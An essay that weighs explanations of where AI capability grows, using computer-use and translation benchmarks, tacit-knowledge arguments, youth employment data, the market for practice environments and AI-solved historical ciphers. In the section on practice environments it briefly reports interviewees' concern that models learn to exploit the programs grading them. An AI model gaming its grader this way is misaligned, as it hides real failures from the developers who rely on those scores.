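| Erdil and colleagues: agents need richer practice data | a reliable agent trained on internet data alone, or a narrow one trained in rich environments | none |
| Bricken: office tasks automated because their data are easy to collect | AI still can't do the tasks after companies have collected the data | May 2030 |
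| Douglas: robots lag because nobody has recorded enough movement | robots still lag after somebody has | none |

### Computer use as a test

Computer use, meaning work through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does it, looked like a good test of whether the amount of recorded data predicts capability, because people do it all day but rarely record it. In June 2025 Patel bet against his guests' forecast of reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, partly because there was no large body of recorded computer use to train on. He also argued that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that ideas that look simple in hindsight tend to take AI researchers years to get working.

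He also acknowledged three ways he might be wrong: training on text might already teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work, reinforcement learning might need less data than he thought, and models might write millions of toy interfaces to practise on. These hedges are reasonable, but together they cover most of the ways progress could have been fast.

Patel gave no forecast for OSWorld, the benchmark of simple computer tasks, but his argument seems to imply that scores should have risen more slowly than informed people expected. Instead they rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, well above the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 60%. College students scored 72% in the original OSWorld study. Scores have kept rising, and in August Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.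 There is little room for further gains, because about a tenth of the tasks have serious errors, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark.

On this reading, Patel's argument failed. There are two ways to defend it, and the review supports each of them up to a point.

OSWorld is partly a test of programming, for which data are plentiful. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with short Python programs. But programming can't account for the whole result. A model that completed every task in both groups by writing code would score 45 out of 100. To reach 72.6, it would also have to complete about half of the remaining tasks, which really depend on the interface. To reach Fable 5's 86.0, it would have to complete about three-quarters of them. Fable 5 also earned its score in a category for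 models with no separate channel for running code, though a model can still open a terminal on the screen and type into it.

The other defence is that the benchmark changed. In July 2025 its developers revised the instructions for most tasks, and some of the corrections may have made impossible tasks possible. The 24.5% and 72.6% scores therefore come from rather different tests. Nobody knows how much the revisions raised scores, but they probably don't account for most of the 48-point difference.

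Epoch AI found that forecasters in the survey who expected high scores tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that staff time would solve, while those who expected low scores thought that language models would struggle with images. The outcome favours the first group, whose reasoning is closer to the commercial-effort explanation than to either version of data abundance.

Patel's argument was more accurate for longer work, at least for a while. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor from the same research group, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to find receipts across several applications and react to an email that arrives halfway through. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, compared with 83.5% on the old benchmark. It could operate the interface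 well enough. The agents tested mostly failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work.

The developers had trouble finding such workflows because companies rarely share them, whereas tutorials for simple operations are common online. The existing-data version therefore fits the gap between short and long tasks quite well, but so does the task-length explanation. Comparing long workflows that are publicly documented with equally long ones that are not would help to separate the two.

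The gap has also been closing. On a later version, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores give partial credit and cover only the tasks that run offline, so they look better than full-completion rates would. Opus 4.8's full-completion rate of 20.6% corresponded to a partial-credit score of 54.8%. For full completion of professional workflows, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page shows a best pass rate of 47.5% on a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Still, the public supply of recorded office work is unlikely to have grown enough in a few months to explain the improvement.

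### Did practice environments supply the missing data?

Defenders of data abundance can reply that companies produced the recordings that the internet lacked. The companies built copies of websites and office programs and let models practise in them millions of times.

Some of this was said in advance. Mechanize had named practice environments as the remedy in May 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, thought that AI would probably overcome its slow learning by such means as building many environments and learning from far more data than any person could. But neither said how many environments computer use would need, or what score they would produce by the end of the year. The same view would have fitted equally well if OSWorld scores had stalled at 35%, because Mechanize had just described the existing environments as rudimentary.

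Better evidence would have been possible. OSWorld's tasks involve different programs, including a spreadsheet, a web browser and a video player. Suppose that in January 2025 a company had announced that it had 5,000 practice environments for spreadsheets, 2,000 for browsers and none for video players, and had predicted that spreadsheet scores would rise at least twice as much as video-player scores by December. If the video-player tasks had then improved just as much, a shortage of practice data could hardly have been what held models back. (The numbers are invented, since companies don't usually publish such counts.)

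The prediction would have to allow for some spillover between programs. In an experiment mentioned in Epoch AI's review, a model trained on data from two operating systems did better on one of them than a model trained on that system alone. Training on one system helped less with the other than training on the other directly. So recorded computer use helps, and part of the benefit carries over to systems that the data don't cover. The experiment didn't measure how much of the rise in 2025 came from such data, but companies could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with the environments and one without.

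### Translation, where the data were counted first

Languages provide a much better test. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, records how much of its text is in each language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared those shares with how well 53 AI models translate. Each model translated the same English passages into one of 29 languages and back, and three AI judges rated how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1.

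This design removes most of the rival explanations. The passages are the same for every language, so task length doesn't vary. The judges always compare two English texts, so checking is equally easy. Tacit knowledge probably varies little, since a fluent bilingual would not find it much harder to translate into Fijian than into German. Commercial effort does vary, because AI companies put more work into the larger languages.

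The correlation between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share was 0.86, which means that the share accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. German, with almost 6% of the archive, scored 0.88. Fijian, with about 0.0001%, scored 0.29. A straight line through these two points gives a rough rule:

$$\text{score} \approx 0.29 + 0.12 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{share}}{0.0001\%}\right)$$

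Each tenfold increase in text raises the score by about 0.12. A language with 0.01% of the archive should score about 0.53, and a score of 0.80 would clearly contradict that prediction. None of the statements by Erdil, Mechanize or Bricken rules out a result this specific.

The pattern is just as strong among the ten Indo-European languages as in the whole set, and nearly as strong without them, so it doesn't come from one language family. Languages with little text may also be further from English in structure, which would lower their scores for another reason. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) partly addresses this. It covers questions about languages, such as how their grammar works, and for all three models tested, the amount of digital material predicted accuracy best. Distance from English was the third-best predictor.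 Burkert and colleagues work for a company that sells language data, so they have an interest in showing that data matter, but their correlation is large and uses a public count.

Maltese is the main exception. It has one of the smallest shares in the set but scores about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that it scores well because it is an official language of the European Union, which leads to carefully translated texts and steady public support. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the score. A forecaster could turn it into a prediction by first counting the EU's translated documents and then saying that Irish, another official language with little text on the web, will also score well above the line.

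More text doesn't help with everything, either. On a separate set of very hard grammar questions, nearly all models did no better than chance in Japanese and Polish, although both languages have plenty of text. These scores exaggerate the weakness, because linguists chose questions that AI models got wrong, and the same models did well on ordinary errors. But many of the questions concern mistakes that native speakers often make. Text written by people will contain those mistakes thousands of times, so a model trained on it may learn to treat them as correct.

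The translation result was not a very risky prediction, because earlier research had already found that AI works worse in languages with few digital resources, and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), a separate benchmark from April, shows a similar collapse. The prediction could still have failed, because the line would have been nearly flat if models learned to translate in general and needed only a little text in each language.

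The gap between languages with little text and those with the most may be narrowing. From the earliest models in the set (2024) to the latest (June 2026), the average score for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The average for those with the most rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was little room to improve. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the languages with little text. Companies may have bought more text in these languages, or models may now need less of it.

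Someone who thinks the amount of existing text limits AI performance in these languages could predict that no model released by the end of 2027 will average 0.85 on M-GATE's ten lowest-resource languages, unless those languages' share of Common Crawl has grown at least tenfold. At the recent pace of improvement, that forecast has a good chance of failing.

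## Tacit knowledge: predictions about what cannot be written down

Some skills leave little trace in any dataset because the people who have them can't fully explain them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but couldn't describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it.

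Computers learned to recognise faces very well from labelled photographs, without anyone having to explain how people do it. So AI may be able to learn a skill even if people can't write it down. A prediction based on tacit knowledge has to specify what else would prevent AI from learning the skill.

### Unwritten, bodily and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by the reason it stays tacit.

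- **Unwritten knowledge** (Collins calls it "relational") is what people could write down but haven't, because it is a secret or because nobody thought it worth mentioning.
- **Bodily knowledge** ("somatic") is the skill of balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can write equations for it, but reading them won't keep a beginner upright.
- **Collective knowledge** belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living among its members. Collins's example is riding the bicycle through traffic, which depends on how drivers and cyclists in that place treat each other.

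Each kind implies a different prediction for AI:

| Kind | What should help AI | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | notes, recordings, access to files | AI still fails after someone has written everything down |
| Bodily | sensors and physical practice | a model trained only on text controls a robot well at the first attempt |
| Collective | taking part in the group | AI that never took part follows the group's changing customs as well as members do |

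Collins thought that only collective knowledge was beyond machines in principle. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both argued computers would never drive. Dreyfus thought driving relied on skills that nobody could turn into explicit instructions. These predictions were risky, and they failed. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. A defender of Collins could reply that the taxis still cope badly with the informal signals people give each other on the road, but would have to name the signals and a date to make that reply testable.

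Conversation is harder for Collins to explain. The conventions of a language belong to its speakers as a group, yet models learned to converse fluently from text, without growing up in any community. Either text contains a lot of collective knowledge or conversation needs less of it than Collins supposed.

### Polanyi's paradox as an economic forecast

In 2014 David Autor, an economist at MIT, applied Polanyi's idea to jobs and called the result "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers had to give computers explicit rules, so computers made much more progress on routine work than on tasks people do easily but can't state rules for. Autor expected work that needs judgment, flexibility and common sense to stay hard to automate. He acknowledged that machine learning might overcome the problem by inferring rules from examples, but he found its results uneven at the time and didn't say when it would succeed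 or fail.

The forecast described conventional software well. Economists now disagree about what the paradox implies for AI. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, summarises a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI overcomes the paradox. On their account AI acquires tacit knowledge from examples, which lets it draft contracts, diagnose problems and advise on strategy. (Autor himself calls the model elegant but of unclear relevance.)

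Other people still use the paradox to argue the opposite. *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026), a notice from MIT's humanities and social science school, describes a *Forbes* article that cites the paradox to explain why AI can't match an executive's intuition. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* similarly argues that generative AI can't capture what people know from practice because it learns from past documents, and that this should ease fears of full replacement. The "(for now)" makes the title compatible with full replacement at any later date. It is also easy to underrate how much expertise AI can supply, as forecasters did when they gave only a 30% chance to the rise in OpenAI's chemical and biological risk rating that Epoch AI recorded for 2025.

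### Patel's forecast about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's version is about what a model can learn on the job. By June 2025 Patel had spent over 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves, but the models didn't improve with use. A model can adapt within a session, but only what someone writes down carries over to the next one. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

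He would take an even bet that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person "for any white collar work". His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He also predicts that if AI progress stalled completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel's even bet commits him to very little, but it implies something about the next year or two. If the chance of success were the same in every year until the end of 2032, there would be about a 21% chance of success by the end of 2027. Patel presumably thought it was lower, because he found it hard to see how models could learn this way within the next few years. Success by then would therefore count against him, while failure would be weak evidence either way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied with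 an earlier date, giving a 50% chance by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

The 2032 forecast also needs clearer wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was inclined to bet against Patel but wanted to settle the details first. "Any" white-collar work could mean every job or just one, and nobody has a measure of how "organically" a model learns. The video editor example would make a better test. Patel could give a human and an AI the same feedback for six months, then choose between their edits without knowing who made which.

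The 25% forecast applied only if AI progress stopped. Progress continued, so nobody can say whether the forecast was right. The forecast also concerns jobs, which depend on wages, law and customer demand as well as on what AI can do.

Patel's obstacle, learning on the job, involves all three of Collins's kinds of knowledge. He complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the reason for it was lost when the tool summarised the session. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a comment in the code. If that works, the knowledge was merely unwritten. Playing the saxophone takes bodily knowledge, and a feel for what an audience will enjoy is closer to collective knowledge. AI might acquire these three kinds at very different times, which a single date for "learning on the job" would hide.

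### Greenblatt's reply: a gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but not with the idea that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, using feedback from colleagues and its own judgment of the results. Current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He considers both weaknesses matters of degree, and both were shrinking.

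He also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was the main limit on AI in most useful work. In mid-2025, AI agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task. A programmer learns something in three hours, but much less than Patel's editors learned over months, so a different weakness was probably the cause. For the podcast tasks, he thought some simple extra training would be enough.

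Counting the corrections an AI model needs to learn Patel's style might settle the disagreement. The date when AI transforms the world won't, because Greenblatt's median for that was also roughly 2032. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new human editor needs 20 corrections, while successive AI models need 2,000, then 500, then 100. That decline would support Greenblatt. The evidence would favor Patel if each new model started out better but still gained nothing lasting from corrections.

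### Toner's grants office

Toner focuses less on skill than on context, meaning everything a worker knows about a particular workplace. Most of a programmer's context is in the code base. By contrast, a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at Georgetown University uses several awkward online portals and looks for guidance in different documents, some of them out of date. She has to know who can approve an exception and whether to email, call or message that person. People help her partly because she has built relationships with them. Toner thinks this context would be very hard to put into a form a model could read, though she doesn't consider it the peak of human intellect.

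Early users of AI reported the same difficulty. Autor's slides reproduce part of a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey about their real jobs, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work. One person's writing, for instance, was specific to their company's products. These answers concern a 2023 chatbot, and giving a model access to company files would remove part of the problem.

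Toner says she isn't calling such work impossible for AI. She wants people to think about the order in which capabilities arrive, but she gives no dates. On a plain reading, she predicts that AI will master programming before grant administration, which was already a safe prediction when she spoke in October 2025.

Her example could support a riskier one. The outdated documents are a case of unwritten knowledge, since someone could correct them. The relationships are closer to collective knowledge. A forecaster who thinks the relationships matter most could predict:

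> At the end of 2027, an AI agent that has had three months' access to a university grants office's portals, documents and messages will resolve fewer routine requests without help than a person hired three months earlier. Giving the agent a full guide written by the previous administrator will close less than half of the gap.

If the guide closed most of the gap, the knowledge would merely have been unwritten, and universities could solve the problem by writing better guides.

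Toner's other example involves bodily experience. Her husband, a chemist, worked with a senior scientist in Germany who had 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience. The scientist could have given advice over a video call, so by a common definition his work was purely cognitive. But she doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on tinkering would give equally good advice. Researchers could test this by showing an AI and an experienced chemist the same video of a faulty apparatus and comparing their diagnoses.

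### Young workers and codified knowledge

The best-known labour-market evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025. It uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to language models, based on earlier ratings made with GPT-4, and compares their employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

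Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% by June 2026, while in the other three it grew about 10%. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

below where they would be if the two groups had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young workers there aren't leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but from a different calculation. On the current measure the gap was 15% in July 2025.

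Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI affects young workers most because it replaces codified knowledge, the book-learning at the core of formal education, more easily than tacit knowledge. They called this only "one possibility" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They already knew about the employment gap when they proposed this explanation, so the gap can't count as a successful prediction.

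Other causes could have produced the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the 16% figure and raised the possibility that higher interest rates were responsible. Another candidate is remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. The August 2026 revision adjusts for several of these at the level of occupations, comparing the most exposed fifth with the least exposed:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
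|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, although the measure of exposure to them predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Controlling for education halves the gap. Something other than AI could be hurting graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, or AI could be hurting them because college teaches codified knowledge. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

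Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and were already declining, relative to others, before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that these occupations have lost about 30 points since their 2020 peak, 13 of which reversed the boom. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data between 2022 and 2024 (2.2 points compared with 13.2), though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Something does seem to be happening to young office workers, but its size and cause are uncertain.

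The revision also includes a direct test of the codified-knowledge idea. GPT-5.4-mini rated 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After an adjustment for the share of graduates, only the tacit result remained statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that experienced people are doing well where experience matters, but that might be true without any AI.

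Even a firm result would be indirect evidence about AI capability, because it concerns whom companies hire. Other explanations would also fit the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners, which is close to the verifiability explanation. Beginners probably also get shorter tasks, which would fit an explanation based on task length. The study makes no forecasts, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) announces a public dashboard that will update the main results every month, so other people can make forecasts.

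### Relabelling a skill once AI has it

The ratings of job titles illustrate the easiest way to protect the tacit-knowledge explanation from a failed prediction, which is to call a skill codified once AI has mastered it. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini included a list of skills already sorted into codified and tacit, with programming listed as codified and described as "formal syntax and logic learned from documentation". That is reasonable for syntax. But economists had earlier used programming in teams as an example of work that depends on shared know-how nobody can put into words, and experienced programmers often can't explain how they guessed where a bug was. If AI were still poor at programming in 2026, someone could have used these facts to argue convincingly that programming is tacit.

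Law and medicine can also be classed as either codified or tacit. The list calls both codified because people learn them from rules and courses. Ide and Talamàs describe drafting contracts and diagnosing problems as work that nobody can codify, and they count AI's ability to do such work as a success. AI's skill at these tasks can therefore be explained by saying either that the tasks are codified or that AI has acquired tacit knowledge. These tasks can't prove either explanation wrong unless each task is labelled codified or tacit beforehand.

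A forecaster can avoid reclassifying skills to fit the results by publishing a list of tacit skills before anyone knows how AI will do on them. The people who sort the skills shouldn't see AI's current scores, and they should say which of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge each skill involves. Two dated lists already exist: Schaal's 2025 index of job tasks and a list that Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave to GPT-5.4-mini. The second lists coaching, resolving conflicts, judging quality and negotiation as tacit. It wasn't intended as a forecast, but anyone who adopts it as one can't later decide that negotiation was codified.

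Negotiation would be a particularly useful test because the tacit-knowledge and ease-of-checking explanations lead to opposite predictions. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a standard contract, a machine can score the resulting price instantly, and a model can practise against simulated sellers thousands of times. Ease of checking therefore implies that AI should soon get better prices than experienced human buyers. If negotiation depends on tacit knowledge that such practice can't supply, the human buyers should still get better prices than AI at the end of 2027 from real sellers who don't know which buyer is the machine.

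## Commercial effort: predictions from where companies spend

According to the commercial-effort explanation, AI is good at whatever companies pay to make it good at. Whether AI learns to haggle well, for example, may depend less on what kind of knowledge haggling takes than on whether a company decides to train a model for it. Companies do buy training for skills as specific as using a particular program. But forecasters can use the explanation only if they know where the effort is going before the results appear, and AI companies publish very little about that.

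### Paying for skills one at a time

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, which companies increasingly design around the tasks they want models to do. He attributes rising benchmark scores to the billions of dollars companies pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older open model Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly, he argues, because its training data is full of mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He thinks Llama 2 would probably still do better on things nobody trains for, such as knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008.

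That last prediction is a good one because anyone can download both models and check. If Qwen3 also won on the forum posts, targeted data would look less important than general improvement. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence. To get some, he proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same computing power. He would bet heavily that the data account for most of the gain. To test the commercial-effort explanation, researchers would also have to check whether the gains were largest in the subjects that the newer data targeted.

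A supply chain of companies now builds practice environments that teach AI models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. In a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel infers that AI companies themselves expect their models to go on generalising poorly and learning little on the job. He argues that a company that expected to automate AI research soon would have no need to teach its models a consultant's PowerPoint skills first.

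Patel discusses one reply, that teaching a skill once in training is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. A simpler reply is that customers will pay for a model that can make slides, so a company that wants revenue this year would buy the PowerPoint training whatever it believed about the longer run. The purchases are therefore weak evidence about its beliefs.

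However, Patel's argument holds only if training on one skill does little for the others, since otherwise the choice of skills to train would not matter.

### The market for practice environments

The most detailed public account of this market is Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Epoch AI published in early 2026. It draws on answers from 18 people at start-ups and AI companies. A seller might build a working copy of Excel and write several hundred tasks for it, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data. Each task comes with a grader, often a program that compares the model's result with a reference answer.

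| What the AI company buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

A copy of Slack with 500 tasks at $1,000 each would therefore cost about $800,000, in line with the six- or seven-figure quarterly contracts that interviewees described as common. The computing power for training can cost more than the tasks. Mechanize, the environment company that Ege Erdil co-founded, estimates it at about $2,400 per task, or $1.2 million for all 500.

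Spending doesn't guarantee a useful product. One researcher complained that many sellers produce buggy imitations of websites that are useless for training. Interviewees worried most about models that learn to exploit the grader, because training then reinforces the exploit.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time before training starts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the success rate is 2%, but a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

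If companies buy environments mostly for tasks that their models can already sometimes do, that complicates any forecast based on spending. Spending would come before improvement even where it isn't the main cause, because both would follow from the model being nearly good enough.

### Effort measured beforehand, effort inferred afterwards

The 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data* makes about the strongest case for the explanation. It attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused work on data by dedicated teams. That may well be right, but the essay has no figures for what either company spent on either field. Without them, effort has to be inferred from the leads themselves, so the explanation would have fit equally well if the leads had been reversed, and it can't predict which company will lead in a field.

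The essay also claims that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if companies had equally good data for those tasks. This claim could turn out to be false, but to test it, someone would have to say, before the models improve, how much data counts as equal.

Spending totals are the easiest figures to find but the least useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That figure came out seven weeks after the quarter ended and isn't split by task. *A Stargate for Data* puts total spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and doesn't split it by task either.

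Even the totals are uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a page by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Those are two of the largest categories, so the gap is hard to explain unless the plan changed or most of the money was spent in-house.

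Forecasters can predict more from evidence about specific tasks. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026; Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that computer use was a high priority for Anthropic and that its work on biology was growing. They also reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, but ChatGPT Agent was already in use by then.

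Job adverts probably appear earlier, because companies need the experts before they can train on the experts' work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions adverts for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. The adverts don't show how soon a model benefits, but contracts with experts typically last at least a quarter, according to Kourabi and Patel, so a lead of several months seems likely.

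Benchmarks are another public sign of where companies spend effort, since companies tend to work on what they can measure. *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), by Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, matches 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations. Only 924 of 18,797 job tasks had at least five benchmark questions, and coverage was better in occupations with a larger total wage bill. The benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any of those that legal secretaries or court clerks do. Mercor calls the results provisional. Mercor left out benchmarks that models have already mastered, so the map misses some past effort, and limited the number of benchmarks from each field. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026) is an earlier and larger count, covering 43 benchmarks. Repeating either count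 every six months would show where developers' attention was moving.

An informal check of commercial signs from early 2026 gives mixed results. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that office workflows were "going to explode this year", because AI companies look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. Models did get much better at long office tasks during 2026. One interviewee said that demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking", and a founder said that these tasks transferred less well to other skills, but mathematics then made the most spectacular progress of any field that year.

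A defender of this explanation can reply that companies had moved their mathematics work in-house. Barber and Denain did hear that companies were building more of their own environments, partly to keep their priorities secret. A forecaster who looked at the companies' olympiad results instead of their purchases would also have expected progress in mathematics. Both points are fair, but they mean that the explanation's predictions depend on how we measure effort, so a forecaster has to choose the measure first.

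### What survey respondents expected from effort

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025, based their predictions on how much effort they expected companies to put into a benchmark. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, because companies train specifically for it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists this benchmark first in its announcements and that some people's job is to raise the score. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning problems, people who forecast 1.2 or more tended to expect companies to optimise heavily for such tasks. The result was 1.13.

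Many respondents made the opposite argument about Cybench, which consists of tasks from hacking competitions. They thought a high score would suggest a dangerous model and bring scrutiny, so companies would be reluctant to report one. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%.

So forecasts were too high where some respondents thought companies were trying hard, and too low where some expected companies to keep quiet. This is weak evidence, because only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, whereas the median includes everyone who answered. Some simply thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. The argument about scrutiny also concerns what companies publish, not what their models can do, so it could be wrong even if effort fully explained capability.

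Comparing progress on the two benchmarks doesn't settle much either, because the result depends on assumptions about faulty problems and starting scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 80.9%, which removed 58% of the failures. On Cybench it rose from 35% to 82%, which removed 72%, so AI apparently improved more on the test that companies were expected to avoid. But if a tenth of the SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty, and Cybench really started at the 45% that a US government institute had already measured, the order reverses, with 74% of failures removed on SWE-bench Verified and 67% on Cybench.

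### Ciphers that nobody was paid to break

AI's success with old ciphers is harder to explain this way, because AI companies had no obvious reason to work on them. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded letter written in 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in six hours, a job that could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. He checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. By mid-October, Tomokiyo said, people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list in about a month.

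There is hardly any market for deciphering old letters. Even historians mostly leave enciphered letters alone, Church said, because they have more important problems to solve. Researchers had been developing AI specifically for ciphers, but the wave of solutions came from general-purpose models. On a plain reading of the commercial-effort explanation, ciphers should have been among the last puzzles AI solved.

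Other explanations do better than commercial effort. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) discusses a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. He says AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing, which is close to the verifiability explanation. The person who set the task, writing for Vals AI, had told the model to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers, so ease of checking helped determine which cipher it tried. One of Schneier's readers linked to an attempted refutation of the solution, so Church's letter is the safer example. Tomokiyo thinks some of the remaining ciphers could stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with. That fits the data abundance explanation, although he said it after seeing which ciphers had been solved.

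Defenders of the commercial effort explanation can reply that work on general reasoning carries over to other tasks. Companies have invested heavily in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, and breaking a cipher draws on similar skills: guessing how the code works, writing a program to test the guess, and trying again. They are probably right. The writer for Vals AI had spent months trying other leading models without a verified solution, so the ability seems to have come with a better general model.

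But the reply is expensive. Suppose we write the improvement on task $i$ as

$$G_i = E_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} E_j$$

where $E_i$ is the effort that companies direct at that task and $w_{ij}$ is the share of the effort on task $j$ that carries over to it. With ten tasks there are ten results to explain and 90 values of $w$. Someone who may choose those values afterwards can fit almost any pattern. If the ciphers had stayed unsolved, the same defender could have set the values for ciphers to zero and pointed out that nobody pays for codebreaking.

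The explanation makes definite predictions again if its proponents say in advance which skills carry over to other tasks. They might say that effort on mathematics and programming helps with any puzzle whose answers a program can test. The predictions would then depend mostly on how easy answers are to check. This reply also weakens Patel's argument, which depends on skills carrying over poorly.

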